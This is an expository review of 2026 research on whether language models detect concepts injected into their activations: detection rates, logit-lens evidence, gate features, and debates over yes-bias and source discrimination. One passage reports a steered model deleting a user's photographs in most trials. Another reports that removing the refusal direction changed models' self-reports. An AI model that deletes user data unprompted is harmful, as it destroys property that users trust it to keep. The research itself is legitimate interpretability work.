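A monkey has to learn by trial and error that an electrical sensation leads to juice, but a researcher can tell a language model what to look for, as Lindsey did in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a text about how a model might access its earlier internal states raised the probability of a correct "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9% in one Qwen model, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The text did not change the model's weights, so the model must already have had some usable trace of the injection, like a monkey that feels the current but has not learned that it leads to juice. The comparison isn't exact, because a prompt also changes how the model processes everything after it, and the same text made a larger Llama model less accurate. Still, a few hundred words of instruction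 may do for a model some of what thousands of trials do for a monkey.

A steering vector comes from the model's own activations, so it is more like current applied to an MT column whose preference researchers have already measured than current applied to an arbitrary piece of cortex. This should make it better at biasing the output and, at low strength, harder to tell from a thought the model might have had anyway. But the vector is a difference between two natural states, which is not itself a natural state, and researchers often add it while the model is processing text on an unrelated subject. A "sea" vector added during a sentence about tax law could stand out because the content doesn't fit, even if nothing about the vector is unusual.

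Steering can also last much longer than a typical burst of current. In all but one of their experiments, Lederman and Mahowald kept the injection on for every token the model wrote. If a detector in the toy model could combine 100 tokens with independent noise, the signal would grow 100-fold and the noise only 10-fold, so two-interval detection would rise from 53% to 76% without any training. Real activations at neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the gain would be smaller. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) also describes how the steered state drifts away from natural activations as the intervention accumulates across tokens. However, if steering starts with the first token, the model has no unsteered tokens for comparison. When it starts partway through, as in Lindsey's main experiment, the model can directly use its stored representations of earlier, unaltered tokens, whereas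 a monkey has to rely on memory.

A model can also infer the steering from its own altered words, while a monkey that makes one eye movement per trial learns almost nothing from its own behavior. Over a long reply, even a weak bias could become obvious. The prediction that moderate steering goes unreported therefore applies to answers the model gives before the steering shows in its text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided this problem by steering the model only while it processed a fixed first exchange, then switching the steering off before asking about it.

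Finally, a language model may have learned to deny what it detects, because training it to behave as an assistant can include teaching it to deny having thoughts or internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the direction associated with refusals from the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, raised its hit rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The rates after removal give a d′ of about 1.8. A model with the same d′ but a hit rate of 10.8% would make a false alarm on fewer than one control trial in 800, so an experiment could easily record none. Removing the direction could therefore have made the model more willing to say yes without making it more sensitive.

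Assistant training does more than suppress reports, though. Before it, the same model said yes on about 40% of trials, with or without an injection. The training may teach a model both to distinguish trials with an injection from those without and not to report the difference. Chance performance in a two-interval task would therefore be stronger evidence that a model detected nothing than a "no" to a direct question.

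The same paper also shows a limit of the toy model. With a single linear detector, if adding a vector raises the reading, adding its opposite lowers it. Yet for 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts in the experiment, the model reported an injection both when steered from the first concept towards the second and when steered the opposite way. Gemma's detector must therefore respond to several directions, or to the size of a change as well as its direction. Training such a detector on a few vectors could transfer to new ones much better than the toy model predicts.

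## Models asked whether a concept was injected

The monkeys in the motion experiments had no way to report that something odd was happening, but a researcher can inject a concept into a language model and ask it whether a concept was injected. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey did this with nine Claude models, and in 2026 several groups did it with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Some models sometimes detect the injection, but usually they don't, and in some experiments they almost never do, even when the injection clearly changes their behaviour.

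### The prompt and the grading

In Lindsey's prompt, a researcher tells the model that half of the trials will contain an injected "thought". After a scripted "Ok." from the model, the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Lindsey used vectors for 50 words, including "dust", "bread", "secrecy" and "algorithms". The vectors were injected at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and at layers throughout the model, with 50 trials for each combination of strength and layer.

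Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent and report an injection before naming the right concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released models made a false alarm in 100 control trials. The 20% is probably slightly too high, because it is the best result from many combinations of layer and strength with only 50 trials each. But picking the luckiest combination can hardly account for the whole difference from zero.

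Steering makes a model more likely to talk about the concept, and answering yes lets it do so. Lindsey therefore tried a version of the prompt that invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. The explanation at the start of the prompt mattered more. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the injection doubled the rate of yes answers, but just 2 of 50 replies hinted at the right concept.

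Detection also depended on which vector was injected. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It reported no random vectors until Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100. In the toy model, a small u·v would explain this low rate, because a random vector barely affects the detector however much it disturbs everything else.

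Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best at this task, but among the other models success did not closely follow capability. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported injections that had not happened, and so did models without any assistant training. Lindsey ran these experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the 2026 studies discussed below used open-weight models, so none of this work shows whether newer closed models do better.

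### Too weak and too strong

At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually answered that it detected nothing, but its denial sometimes referred to the injected concept. With the "ocean" vector active, one reply read: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." This fits the prediction that moderate steering will change a model's output without the model reporting it.

At high strengths the injected concept dominated the model's responses. Under the "dust" vector, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and under the "vegetables" vector it remarked that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Stronger injections produced garbled text. Successful reports were most common at strengths 2 and 4 and gave way to nonsense above that, so the prediction that strong steering will both disrupt performance and become noticeable is only half right for these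 models. A steered model has to write its report with the same activations that the vector has overwhelmed, whereas a monkey with a strong current in MT can still choose a target because most of its brain is unaffected.

This also complicates the scoring. Lederman and Mahowald calculated detection rates only from replies that were coherent or that denied any ability to introspect. For Llama 3.1 405B, they kept injection strengths at which at least 5% of replies were usable at every layer, so some rates may be based on a small minority of the model's replies.

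The injection layer also mattered. When Lindsey injected the "amphitheaters" vector at a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, mentioned amphitheaters, and only then remarked that this was odd. Here the model probably inferred the injection from its own words, which is the assumption behind the grading rules.

### Words the model did not choose

Lindsey also tested whether a model would treat an injected concept as its own intention. Some models let users write part of the reply, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually apologised and called the answer an accident.

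Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the "bread" vector active while the model processed the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. The model accepted the word as intentional more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the prefilled word did not have a similar effect. Apparently, the model was comparing the word with a record of what it had been about to say, and the injection had altered that record.

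In this test, the model treated the injection's effect as its own plan. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly over halfway through the model, earlier than the layer that worked best for detection. Checking a word against an earlier plan and detecting an injected thought therefore seem to rely on different mechanisms.

In another test, Lindsey injected a concept while the model processed an unrelated sentence. All nine models performed well above chance both at repeating the sentence and at naming something related to the concept when Lindsey asked what word they were thinking about. So the injection doesn't have to overwrite the text. But the models never had to identify whether the concept had come from the text or from somewhere else.

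### A signal behind the "no"

A model that answers "no" may still carry evidence of the injection, just as a cautious monkey can keep answering "no" to faint sensations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for such evidence in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. They steered the model only during the first exchange, then started its reply to the later question with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". With no background information in the prompt, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. An experimenter who sampled a few hundred replies would have concluded that the model did not detect the injection.

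The logit lens gave a different result. This method converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer directly into word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. The steering covered layers 21 to 42, but a difference between injected and control trials appeared only around layer 48. It was largest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% on injected trials. The last two or three layers then reduced it sharply.

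Lederman and Mahowald saw the same late suppression in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When a model answered "no" on an injected trial, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials. Injection lowered this ratio for ordinary questions with the answer "no", so the increase was not due to a general bias towards "yes".

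The right prompt can help a model report whether a concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined the explanatory text mentioned earlier with the abstract of Lindsey's study, which raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The d′ of the answers rose from about 0.1 to about 2.2, so the added text did more than make the model more likely to say yes.

Across 24 combinations of question and background text, accuracy (the average of the success rates on injected and control trials) ranged from roughly chance to 84%. This supports the prediction that detection will depend on context, though, as noted earlier, that prediction is easy to confirm. Surprisingly, the best combination paired meaningless filler text with a question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". The same question without any background text gave 68%.

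The researchers steered the background text along with the rest of the exchange, so the vector altered more tokens when the text was longer. This may be why filler helped, much as monkeys detect stimulation of IT more easily when looking at a picture than at a blank screen. However, filler had little effect when the researchers asked directly about an injected thought. A model can also answer the question about salience just because the concept is active, without noticing an intervention.

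Results from other models were less consistent. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% accuracy when given the explanatory text and asked about an injected thought. The same text reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, well below chance. A prompt that reveals hidden detection in one model can therefore produce misleading answers in another.

### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B both reported injections far more often than they could name the injected concept. Depending on the layer, Llama reported an injection in 4.3% to 31.7% of usable replies and named the right concept in at most 12.9%. It gave no false alarms in 50 control trials.

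The wrong guesses suggest that this is because the models lack even partial access to the injected concept. With partial access, we would expect near misses, such as "lake" for "ocean", but 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The remaining guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words, whatever the injected concept. When the researchers told Qwen to "name a word" without any injection, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%, so "apple" may simply be its default answer.

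Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect *that* something is unusual without knowing *what*. When a model does name the right concept, the steering has probably made it more likely to say the word, as steering always does. The researchers tested this account in several ways:

- They replaced the scripted "Ok." with the concept word, so that the model appeared to have blurted out "Bread." At one layer this raised correct naming in Qwen from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. Without an injection, the odd word caused no false alarms.
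- They stopped the steering at the end of the question. Detection hardly changed, but when the injection was at a middle or late layer, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
- They measured when the guesses appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. Often the first token of the reply already settled whether the model claimed to detect anything.

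The finding from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is harder to explain. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, shuffled each time, and read its choice of number from a late layer after they had turned the steering off. A general tendency to say the injected word would not help it pick the right number. The model chose correctly 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". They summarised the results as mutual information, which measures how far the model's choice narrows down the injected concept. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, where guessing gives 0 and perfect identification of the nine concepts gives 3.17.

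So information about the concept survives inside the model. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. Their data support it, because with the prompts that best helped the model identify the concept, it detected injections no better than chance. A model can apparently pick the injected concept from a list when it cannot tell that there was an injection, and a different model can report an injection but not name the concept.

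### A default "no" and how an injection switches it off

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the detection of injected concepts through the layers of Gemma 3 27B. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. The researchers used a separately trained tool to break the activity of the feed-forward networks into features, which each tend to respond to one kind of content. The paper describes two groups of features that matter for detection.

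Gate features are active by default and push the model towards answering "no". Evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the steering gets stronger. Each responds to a change in its own preferred direction. Together they suppress the gates, and with enough suppression the model can answer "yes".

A sketch with invented numbers shows how this differs from the toy model's single detector. Take two evidence carriers that respond to opposite changes along a direction u, and one gate:

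e₁ = max(0, u·h − 1)

e₂ = max(0, −u·h − 1)

gate = max(0, 5 − e₁ − e₂)

Suppose u·h = 0 without steering. Both carriers are then 0 and the gate is 5, so the model answers no. Steering that raises u·h to 4 gives e₁ = 3, and steering that lowers it to −4 gives e₂ = 3. Either way, the gate falls to 2. This explains how a model can report an injection whether researchers steer it from one concept towards another or in the opposite direction. The real model has hundreds of thousands of candidate evidence carriers, and no small group of them is essential.

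To test the account, the researchers reset the leading gate features on steered trials to their unsteered levels, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' steered levels into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the evidence carriers instead roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

Naming the concept relied much less on the gates. When the researchers began the reply by stating that there was an injected thought and let the model complete it, resetting the gates reduced correct answers only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Lederman and Mahowald, using different models and a different method, also found evidence that detection and identification are largely separate.

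### Where the default comes from

Models never encounter injected vectors during ordinary training, so it is puzzling that they can detect them. Preference training seems to be part of the explanation. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes first, only teaches the model to imitate good answers.

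The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B released a copy of the model from each stage of training, which let the researchers compare the stages. The original model and the copy made after supervised fine-tuning both often claimed to detect injections on control trials. The copy made after DPO was the first to have almost no false alarms and a moderate hit rate.

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned copy further in different ways. Standard DPO on 5,000 pairs raised the hit rate to 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. Shuffling which answer in each pair was the preferred one removed almost all of this benefit. Training the copy only to imitate the preferred answers left the hit rate 13.5 points below the false-alarm rate, so that model reported an injection less often when there was one. Training on any one domain of the data gave at least some ability to tell trials with an injection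 from trials without one.

Preference training therefore does not need to teach a model anything about injections. In Gemma, the gate responded much more weakly to steering in the original model than in the trained assistant. One reading is that preference training builds a firm default "no", which the model's existing responses to unusual activity can then suppress. This would explain the lack of false alarms better than it explains why the evidence carriers exist.

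To counter the learned denials described earlier, the researchers removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations. If r is that direction, with length 1, the altered residual stream is

h′ = h − (r·h)r

which leaves everything except the component along r. The hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave similar results. The gates still worked as before, so the change did not simply dismantle the default "no".

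The change also raised the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. After the change, about 90% of the yes answers would be right in an experiment where half of the trials contain an injection, but only about 8% would be right if one conversation in a hundred contained one. The change may also have made the model more willing to say yes without making it more sensitive. The researchers greatly increased detection without any false alarms by adding a small trained vector to the model, but that is closer to training a detector than to uncovering an existing one.

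### Finding the altered token

Asking *where* a concept was injected largely avoids the problem of models saying yes too readily. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models ten labelled tokens and either injected a concept at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". The researchers read the answer from the probabilities for the first token of the reply, so they did not need a second model to grade it, and the model could not draw on anything it had already written.

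Gemma-3-12B found the right token on 66% of injected trials, Qwen3-4B on 54% and Llama-3.1-8B on 44%, averaged over six kinds of label. Chance was 10%. On trials without an injection, they correctly answered "none" 88%, 89% and 63% of the time. Random vectors of the same length produced below-chance accuracy. The models' accuracy is impressive for small models without special training. But the researchers had chosen the layer and strength that worked best for each model and kept only the 300 concepts it had located most accurately, so the figures describe favourable conditions.

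Zou and colleagues found that the answer depended on two small groups of attention heads. In the middle layers, 32 gate heads affected whether the model reported a position at all. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their normal ones during an injected trial, the model answered "none" more often. One or two router heads in a later layer helped determine which position it named. In one test, the researchers gave the gate heads their outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads their outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3% to 5%.

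In Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, removing whole layers of attention barely affected detection, which depended mostly on the feed-forward networks. The tasks probably explain the difference. In Lindsey's test, the vector is still active at the token where the model begins its answer, so the evidence is already there. In the ten-token task, the vector is active at one earlier token, and only attention can carry the evidence to later tokens. Both studies separate the decision to report something from the content of the report, but their "gates" are different parts of the network.

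Zou and colleagues also examined why models located some concepts more accurately than others by comparing the changes that each injection caused in the gate heads' inputs. For easily located concepts, the main change was only 8% to 22% larger, but its match to the pattern the heads detect was 20% to 80% stronger. In the toy model's terms, the concepts differed more in their alignment with the detector than in the size of the disturbance.

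### Models that reported nothing

Other tests have found no detection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered internal states of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked whether anything in their computation had changed. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen intervention trial gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen control trial, with ties counting half. AUROC can be read as the proportion correct in a two-interval task. Across 11,216 pairs of trials it was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, and a statistical test ruled out all but a tiny advantage over chance.

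The models' activations nevertheless contained evidence of the interventions. In the two models that Ferrara checked most closely, a simple classifier trained on the activations recognised interventions with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. A model that Ferrara had trained to report interventions made no errors in 200 trials, so the test could register detection when it occurred. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that could be scored, but stated lower confidence after an intervention. The AUROC for its confidence was 0.647, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.5.

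This suggests that detection is not a general ability to notice any change inside the network. It doesn't refute the positive results, most of which came from larger models and from vectors, layers and strengths that researchers had selected because they worked.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), Ferrara later tested a case with more obvious practical importance, using a direction that other researchers had found in several open-weight models. The direction separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this pain vector to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while they carried out 120 neutral tasks, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed and offered five answers: pain, sadness, fear, an unemotional push, or nothing. For comparison, the models also answered with the vector removed, after seeing only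 the text they had written while it was applied.

The models almost never chose pain. Qwen2.5-32B never chose it in 2,880 steered trials. Llama chose it in 4 of 120 trials with one wording at the highest strength, but also in 3 of 120 when it saw only the text. When the vector stayed active during the question, at about the strength that had changed behaviour in the original research, pain still made up at most 1.9% of answers in any version of the models. At a much higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports, but also in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else.

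A classifier could distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy from the activations at the point where the report began. Small trained additions to the models could also report the right state on every new task. As in the earlier null result, the activations contained the information in a usable form, but the models' ordinary answers did not reflect it.

Training a model to stop denying feelings did not help either. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered one version of the question with "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials, with or without an injection. The training greatly changed the model's willingness to report something but not its ability to recognise pain. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma worked better, since it at least avoided false alarms in most control trials.

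The pain vector may be misnamed. When Llama completed sentences under it, the model wrote about being guilty, stupid or worthless, and never used words for physical pain. If the vector mainly represents low self-worth to the model, a failure to choose the word "pain" is weaker evidence about introspection. But the models could also have reported that something had changed, and with very few exceptions they did not.

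The vector did affect the models' choices. Ferrara offered Qwen2.5-32B two buttons, one to delete a user's photographs and one to turn on a desk lamp. With the pain vector active, the model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% under the sadness vector. In a related button task, the model never named pain after a harmful choice when Ferrara asked with the state restored. This is the closest match so far to the motion experiments, in which a current shifted the monkeys' choices without any sign that they noticed. Unlike the monkeys, the model was asked about the change and had a way to report it.

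## Whether a model's yes refers to the intervention

A model that answers "yes" when researchers inject a concept and "no" when they don't is responding to the injection but may not be reporting it. The injection could make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Control trials can't rule this out, because without an injection such a model would correctly say no. Or the model may detect something unusual but be unable to tell whether the cause is in its activations or in the text it has just read. Several researchers tested these explanations in 2026, almost entirely on open-weight models.

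### Saying yes to everything

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested Llama-3.1-8B for a general bias towards yes. They gave the model a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and injected a concept only at that sentence's tokens. Then they asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in the sentence and told it to answer YES or NO.

Instead of counting answers, they compared logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. If g is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, then the probability of YES, considering only these two answers, is

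P(YES) = 1 / (1 + e^−g)

Without an injection, g was −3.96, which makes the probability of YES about 2%. The strongest injection at the first layer raised g by an average of 3.19, to −0.77, which makes the probability about 32%. Detection accuracy was 97.3% after correcting for the model's usual preference for NO.

They then kept the injections the same but asked questions like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At the same layer and strength, g rose by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by only 0.01 on average. The apparent detection was therefore just a general shift in the model's answers.

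Lindsey had already tried a control of this kind on Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and found that injections did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions. In the essay *Introspection or entropy?*, Agastya Sridharan objects that counting answers can miss a large shift. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which an injection raises g by 3 for both questions:

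| Question | g before | P(YES) before | g after | P(YES) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | −2 | 12% | 1 | 73% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | 0.005% | −7 | 0.09% |

The model would now usually claim to detect an injection, but would probably not say that the Earth is flat even once in a few hundred trials. An experimenter who counted answers would wrongly conclude that the injection had affected only the first question. Lindsey's control therefore doesn't show whether Claude has such a bias.

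Sridharan compared the logits in 14 open-weight models from five families, using 50 concepts. Averaged over the models, injections raised g by only 0.013 more for the question about injected thoughts than for factual questions. But this difference varied widely between models. It was 4.14 in Qwen-1.7B and 3.27 in Llama-3B, but −2.83 in Qwen-32B and −2.79 in OLMo-7B. These results support neither a general ability to detect injections nor an equal shift on every question.

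### Losing confidence in any answer

Sridharan suggests that an injection makes a model less certain of whatever it was going to answer, which raises the entropy, or spread, of its answer probabilities. In the simplest version, an injection multiplies g by a number between 0 and 1. If it halves g, a question that starts at −8 moves up by 4, one at −2 moves up by 1, and one at +6 moves down by 3. In the experiments, the questions that started with the strongest "no" did shift furthest towards yes.

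To test the idea further, Sridharan reversed the questions, asking "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" and "Is the Earth round?" A bias towards yes should push the answer about the Earth further towards yes, whereas a loss of confidence should push it towards no.

Individual models gave mixed results. Injections pushed the factual answers towards no in Qwen-8B, Qwen-235B and Gemma-27B, but towards yes in Gemma-1B. They made Qwen-14B more likely to claim there had been no injection. In Mistral-123B, the answer about control trials moved towards no while the factual answers moved towards yes, as we might expect from a model that detects injections. Across all the questions, though, the starting value of g largely predicted the shift.

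If injections do reduce confidence, the comparison with factual questions is biased against the models. A model is probably more confident that the Earth isn't flat than that nobody has injected a thought, so a loss of confidence shifts its factual answer more. A model that can detect some injections could therefore shift less on the question about injections than on the factual one.

A loss of confidence can't by itself explain a model saying yes more than half the time, because it can raise g to 0 but no further.

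Lederman and Mahowald's control on two larger models is hard to reconcile with either explanation, because in the middle layers, injections pushed the answers to ordinary questions further towards "no". They measured the ratio of the two probabilities, whose logarithm is g, so Sridharan's objection to counting answers doesn't apply. However, this result is for the middle layers, not the models' final answers.

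Sridharan also asked the models whether they detected a thought about a particular concept while injecting either that concept or a very different one. For example, the question might be about oceans while the "masquerades" vector was active. None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards yes when the question named the injected concept. This is mainly evidence against identification, though Sridharan counts it as evidence against introspection. A model that detects only that something is unusual would behave the same way.

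A member of Pearson-Vogel's group replied under the essay that Sridharan had left the steering on while the models answered. This adds noise to the answer and makes the model more likely to say the injected word. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments, the model could still identify the concept with the steering off while it answered, which they say rules out generic noise.

This is a good answer to the objection about naming the concept. It is a less complete answer to the objection about saying yes, because Hahami and colleagues also limited the injection to an earlier sentence, and their model still became more likely to say yes to everything.

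### Asking where or how strongly

To avoid the bias towards yes, Hahami and colleagues asked where the injection was, as Zou and colleagues did with single tokens. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences, injected a concept at one of them, and asked for that sentence's number. They repeated this with the injection at each of the ten positions, so the model could not do well just by favouring one number. It identified the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

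In a second test, they injected the same concept at two sentences with different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. With strengths of 3 and 7, the model was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse when the strengths were closer together. So the model could locate and compare injections when the question required it, even though its earlier "yes" had given no information about them.

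In a follow-up, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested six models from two families before any special training. When asked to choose among five sentences, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters did no better than chance, while the 3-billion and 8-billion versions reached about 65% and 88%. Three Gemma 4 models with 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters reached about 85%, 90% and 95% when comparing the strengths of injected abstract concepts.

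These results come from the layer and strength at which each model did best. Averaged over the layers and strengths tested, the 8-billion Llama model identified the right sentence out of ten only 16.8% of the time and picked the stronger injection 44.1% of the time, which is below chance. Even when a bias towards yes can't interfere, the model detects injections only under quite narrow conditions.

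The layers at which injections were easiest to detect also raise a doubt about what the model is detecting. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, the model was best at locating injections made at layer 2 and at comparing the strengths of injections made at layer 3. It fell to chance in both tasks when the injection came much later. The researchers suggest that a late injection leaves too few layers to use the signal. But an early injection alters the sentence before the model has done much with it, so almost the whole network processes it much as it would a sentence with an odd word in it. The model may only have to find the odd one out. All the sentences were ordinary, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have picked a strangely worded sentence instead.

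### A prompt that pushes the same concept

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, compared injections directly with strange text. They added a third condition, called "gaslight", to the usual injected and normal trials. In this condition, they left the activations unchanged and put 20 sentences before the usual prompt to push the model towards a concept. If the concept was sushi, for example, the model read that it was obsessed with sushi, that sushi was life and that it must bring up sushi in every response.

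They tested five open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, using 32 concepts. On injected trials, they added the concept vector only while the model processed the final question, "Trial 1: What do you detect?" For Gemma-3-27B, they also steered the reply, because steering the prompt alone had no effect on what the model wrote. For each model, they reported the layer and strength at which it detected injections most accurately.

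In the two-way task, the model could answer only that the researcher had or had not injected a thought. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false alarms on normal trials and a fair number of hits on injected ones. But they also reported injections on gaslight trials. Gemma reported an injection on 10.9% of injected trials and no normal trials, but on 48.5% of gaslight trials. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything.

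The two-way result is weak evidence on its own. A model that has just read 20 sentences about sushi has, in a sense, had a thought put into its mind, and its only other option is to answer that nothing happened.

This explanation does not apply to the three-way task, where the prompt explains that the researcher will inject a thought on a third of the trials, manipulate the prompt on another third and do nothing on the rest. The model has to say which kind of trial it is in. In the main version, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose "injected thought" disproportionately often, while Qwen3-32B was strongly biased toward answering that nothing had happened. Gemma also failed.

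Singh and colleagues tried a second version, in which they laid the instructions out as a conversation. Llama-3.1-70B then gave the following answers:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Pushed the concept in the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

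Llama reported some kind of intervention on 78% of injected trials and 34% of normal ones, a d′ of about 1.2. But when it did, it attributed the intervention to an "injected thought" rather than the prompt on only 52% of injected trials, compared with 38% of gaslight trials. That is a d′ of about 0.3 for telling the two sources apart. The rates on injected trials also varied a lot between concepts, so even this small difference may not be reliable.

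Of the four questions at the start, Llama did fairly well on detection but poorly on source discrimination. The models that passed the two-way task failed the three-way task with every wording the researchers tried. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the failure, because the researchers tried injections at layers up to the end of the network and Llama did best at layer 2.

The manipulation in the gaslight trials was visible in the prompt, so a model could have recognised it without any access to its own activations. Yet Llama answered "nothing" on 55% of these trials. It may not have counted the 20 sentences as a manipulation, or it may have misunderstood what the three answers meant. Some of the failure may therefore come from difficulty with the task rather than an inability to tell an injection from unusual text.

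The models' confusion resembles that of the monkeys that reported stimulation of IT when only the picture had changed. But the models got no feedback, while the monkeys got it on every trial and learned within a day to dismiss most altered pictures. The exceptions were pictures that researchers had designed to pass for stimulation.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in the strong sense, by which they mean a dedicated ability to inspect one's own internal states. The first, privileged access, requires the report to depend on something in the model's internal states that the input alone does not reveal. Concept injection meets this condition by design, because the text does not show whether the researcher has added a vector.

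Singh and colleagues found that another kind of experiment fails this test. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a model sentences about people's actions, each with a label calculated from the model's own activations, and asked it to predict the labels of new sentences. The model's success may not show that it could read its activations, because Singh and colleagues predicted some of these labels at least as well with a simple classifier that had access only to the initial vectors for the input words, before any layer had processed them. When they created labels that no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

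A second experiment of this kind had a similar problem. The prompt contained a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and a model had to predict how strongly its own knowledge, in this case that the capital is Paris, competed with that claim. Gemma-3-27B predicted the category for its own knowledge with 48% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only the initial vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" reached 55%, and one that saw those for "France" and "Rome" reached 57%. A model could therefore succeed by using familiar facts about the words, such as how common they are.

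The second condition is second-order computation, which means the report has to come from a representation *about* another of the model's representations, such as "my normal state has been altered". Using an internal state is not enough, because a language model uses its internal states for everything. When it judges whether a film review is positive, its answer comes from its activations, but we wouldn't normally call that introspection.

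Accurate reports don't establish this condition. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of the activation vector exceeds some limit could detect injections reliably, because injections often make the vector longer. But the rule would contain no representation of an altered state, just as a thermostat can respond to temperature without representing it as temperature.

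The three-way task doesn't test this condition either, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. It tests whether a model can identify the source of a disturbance, not whether it introspects in the strong sense. A model could pass by learning a signature that injections leave and text does not, much as the rule above uses length. A model that represented its own state accurately, but not how that state arose, would fail.

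Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would make a second-order representation more plausible:

- The representation responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, and not just to one kind of injection.
- Other parts of the model use it, for example to express less confidence or to change how the model proceeds.
- It responds to the abnormality itself rather than to a cue that usually comes with it. If the cue is a long activation vector, researchers could test interventions that leave the length unchanged and ordinary inputs that increase it.

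Researchers would probably have to look inside the model to establish any of these. Macar and colleagues traced detection circuits in Gemma, which Singh and colleagues regard as a first step. The evidence carriers and gates described earlier account for some of the model's yes answers, but they could still be an elaborate version of the rule about length.

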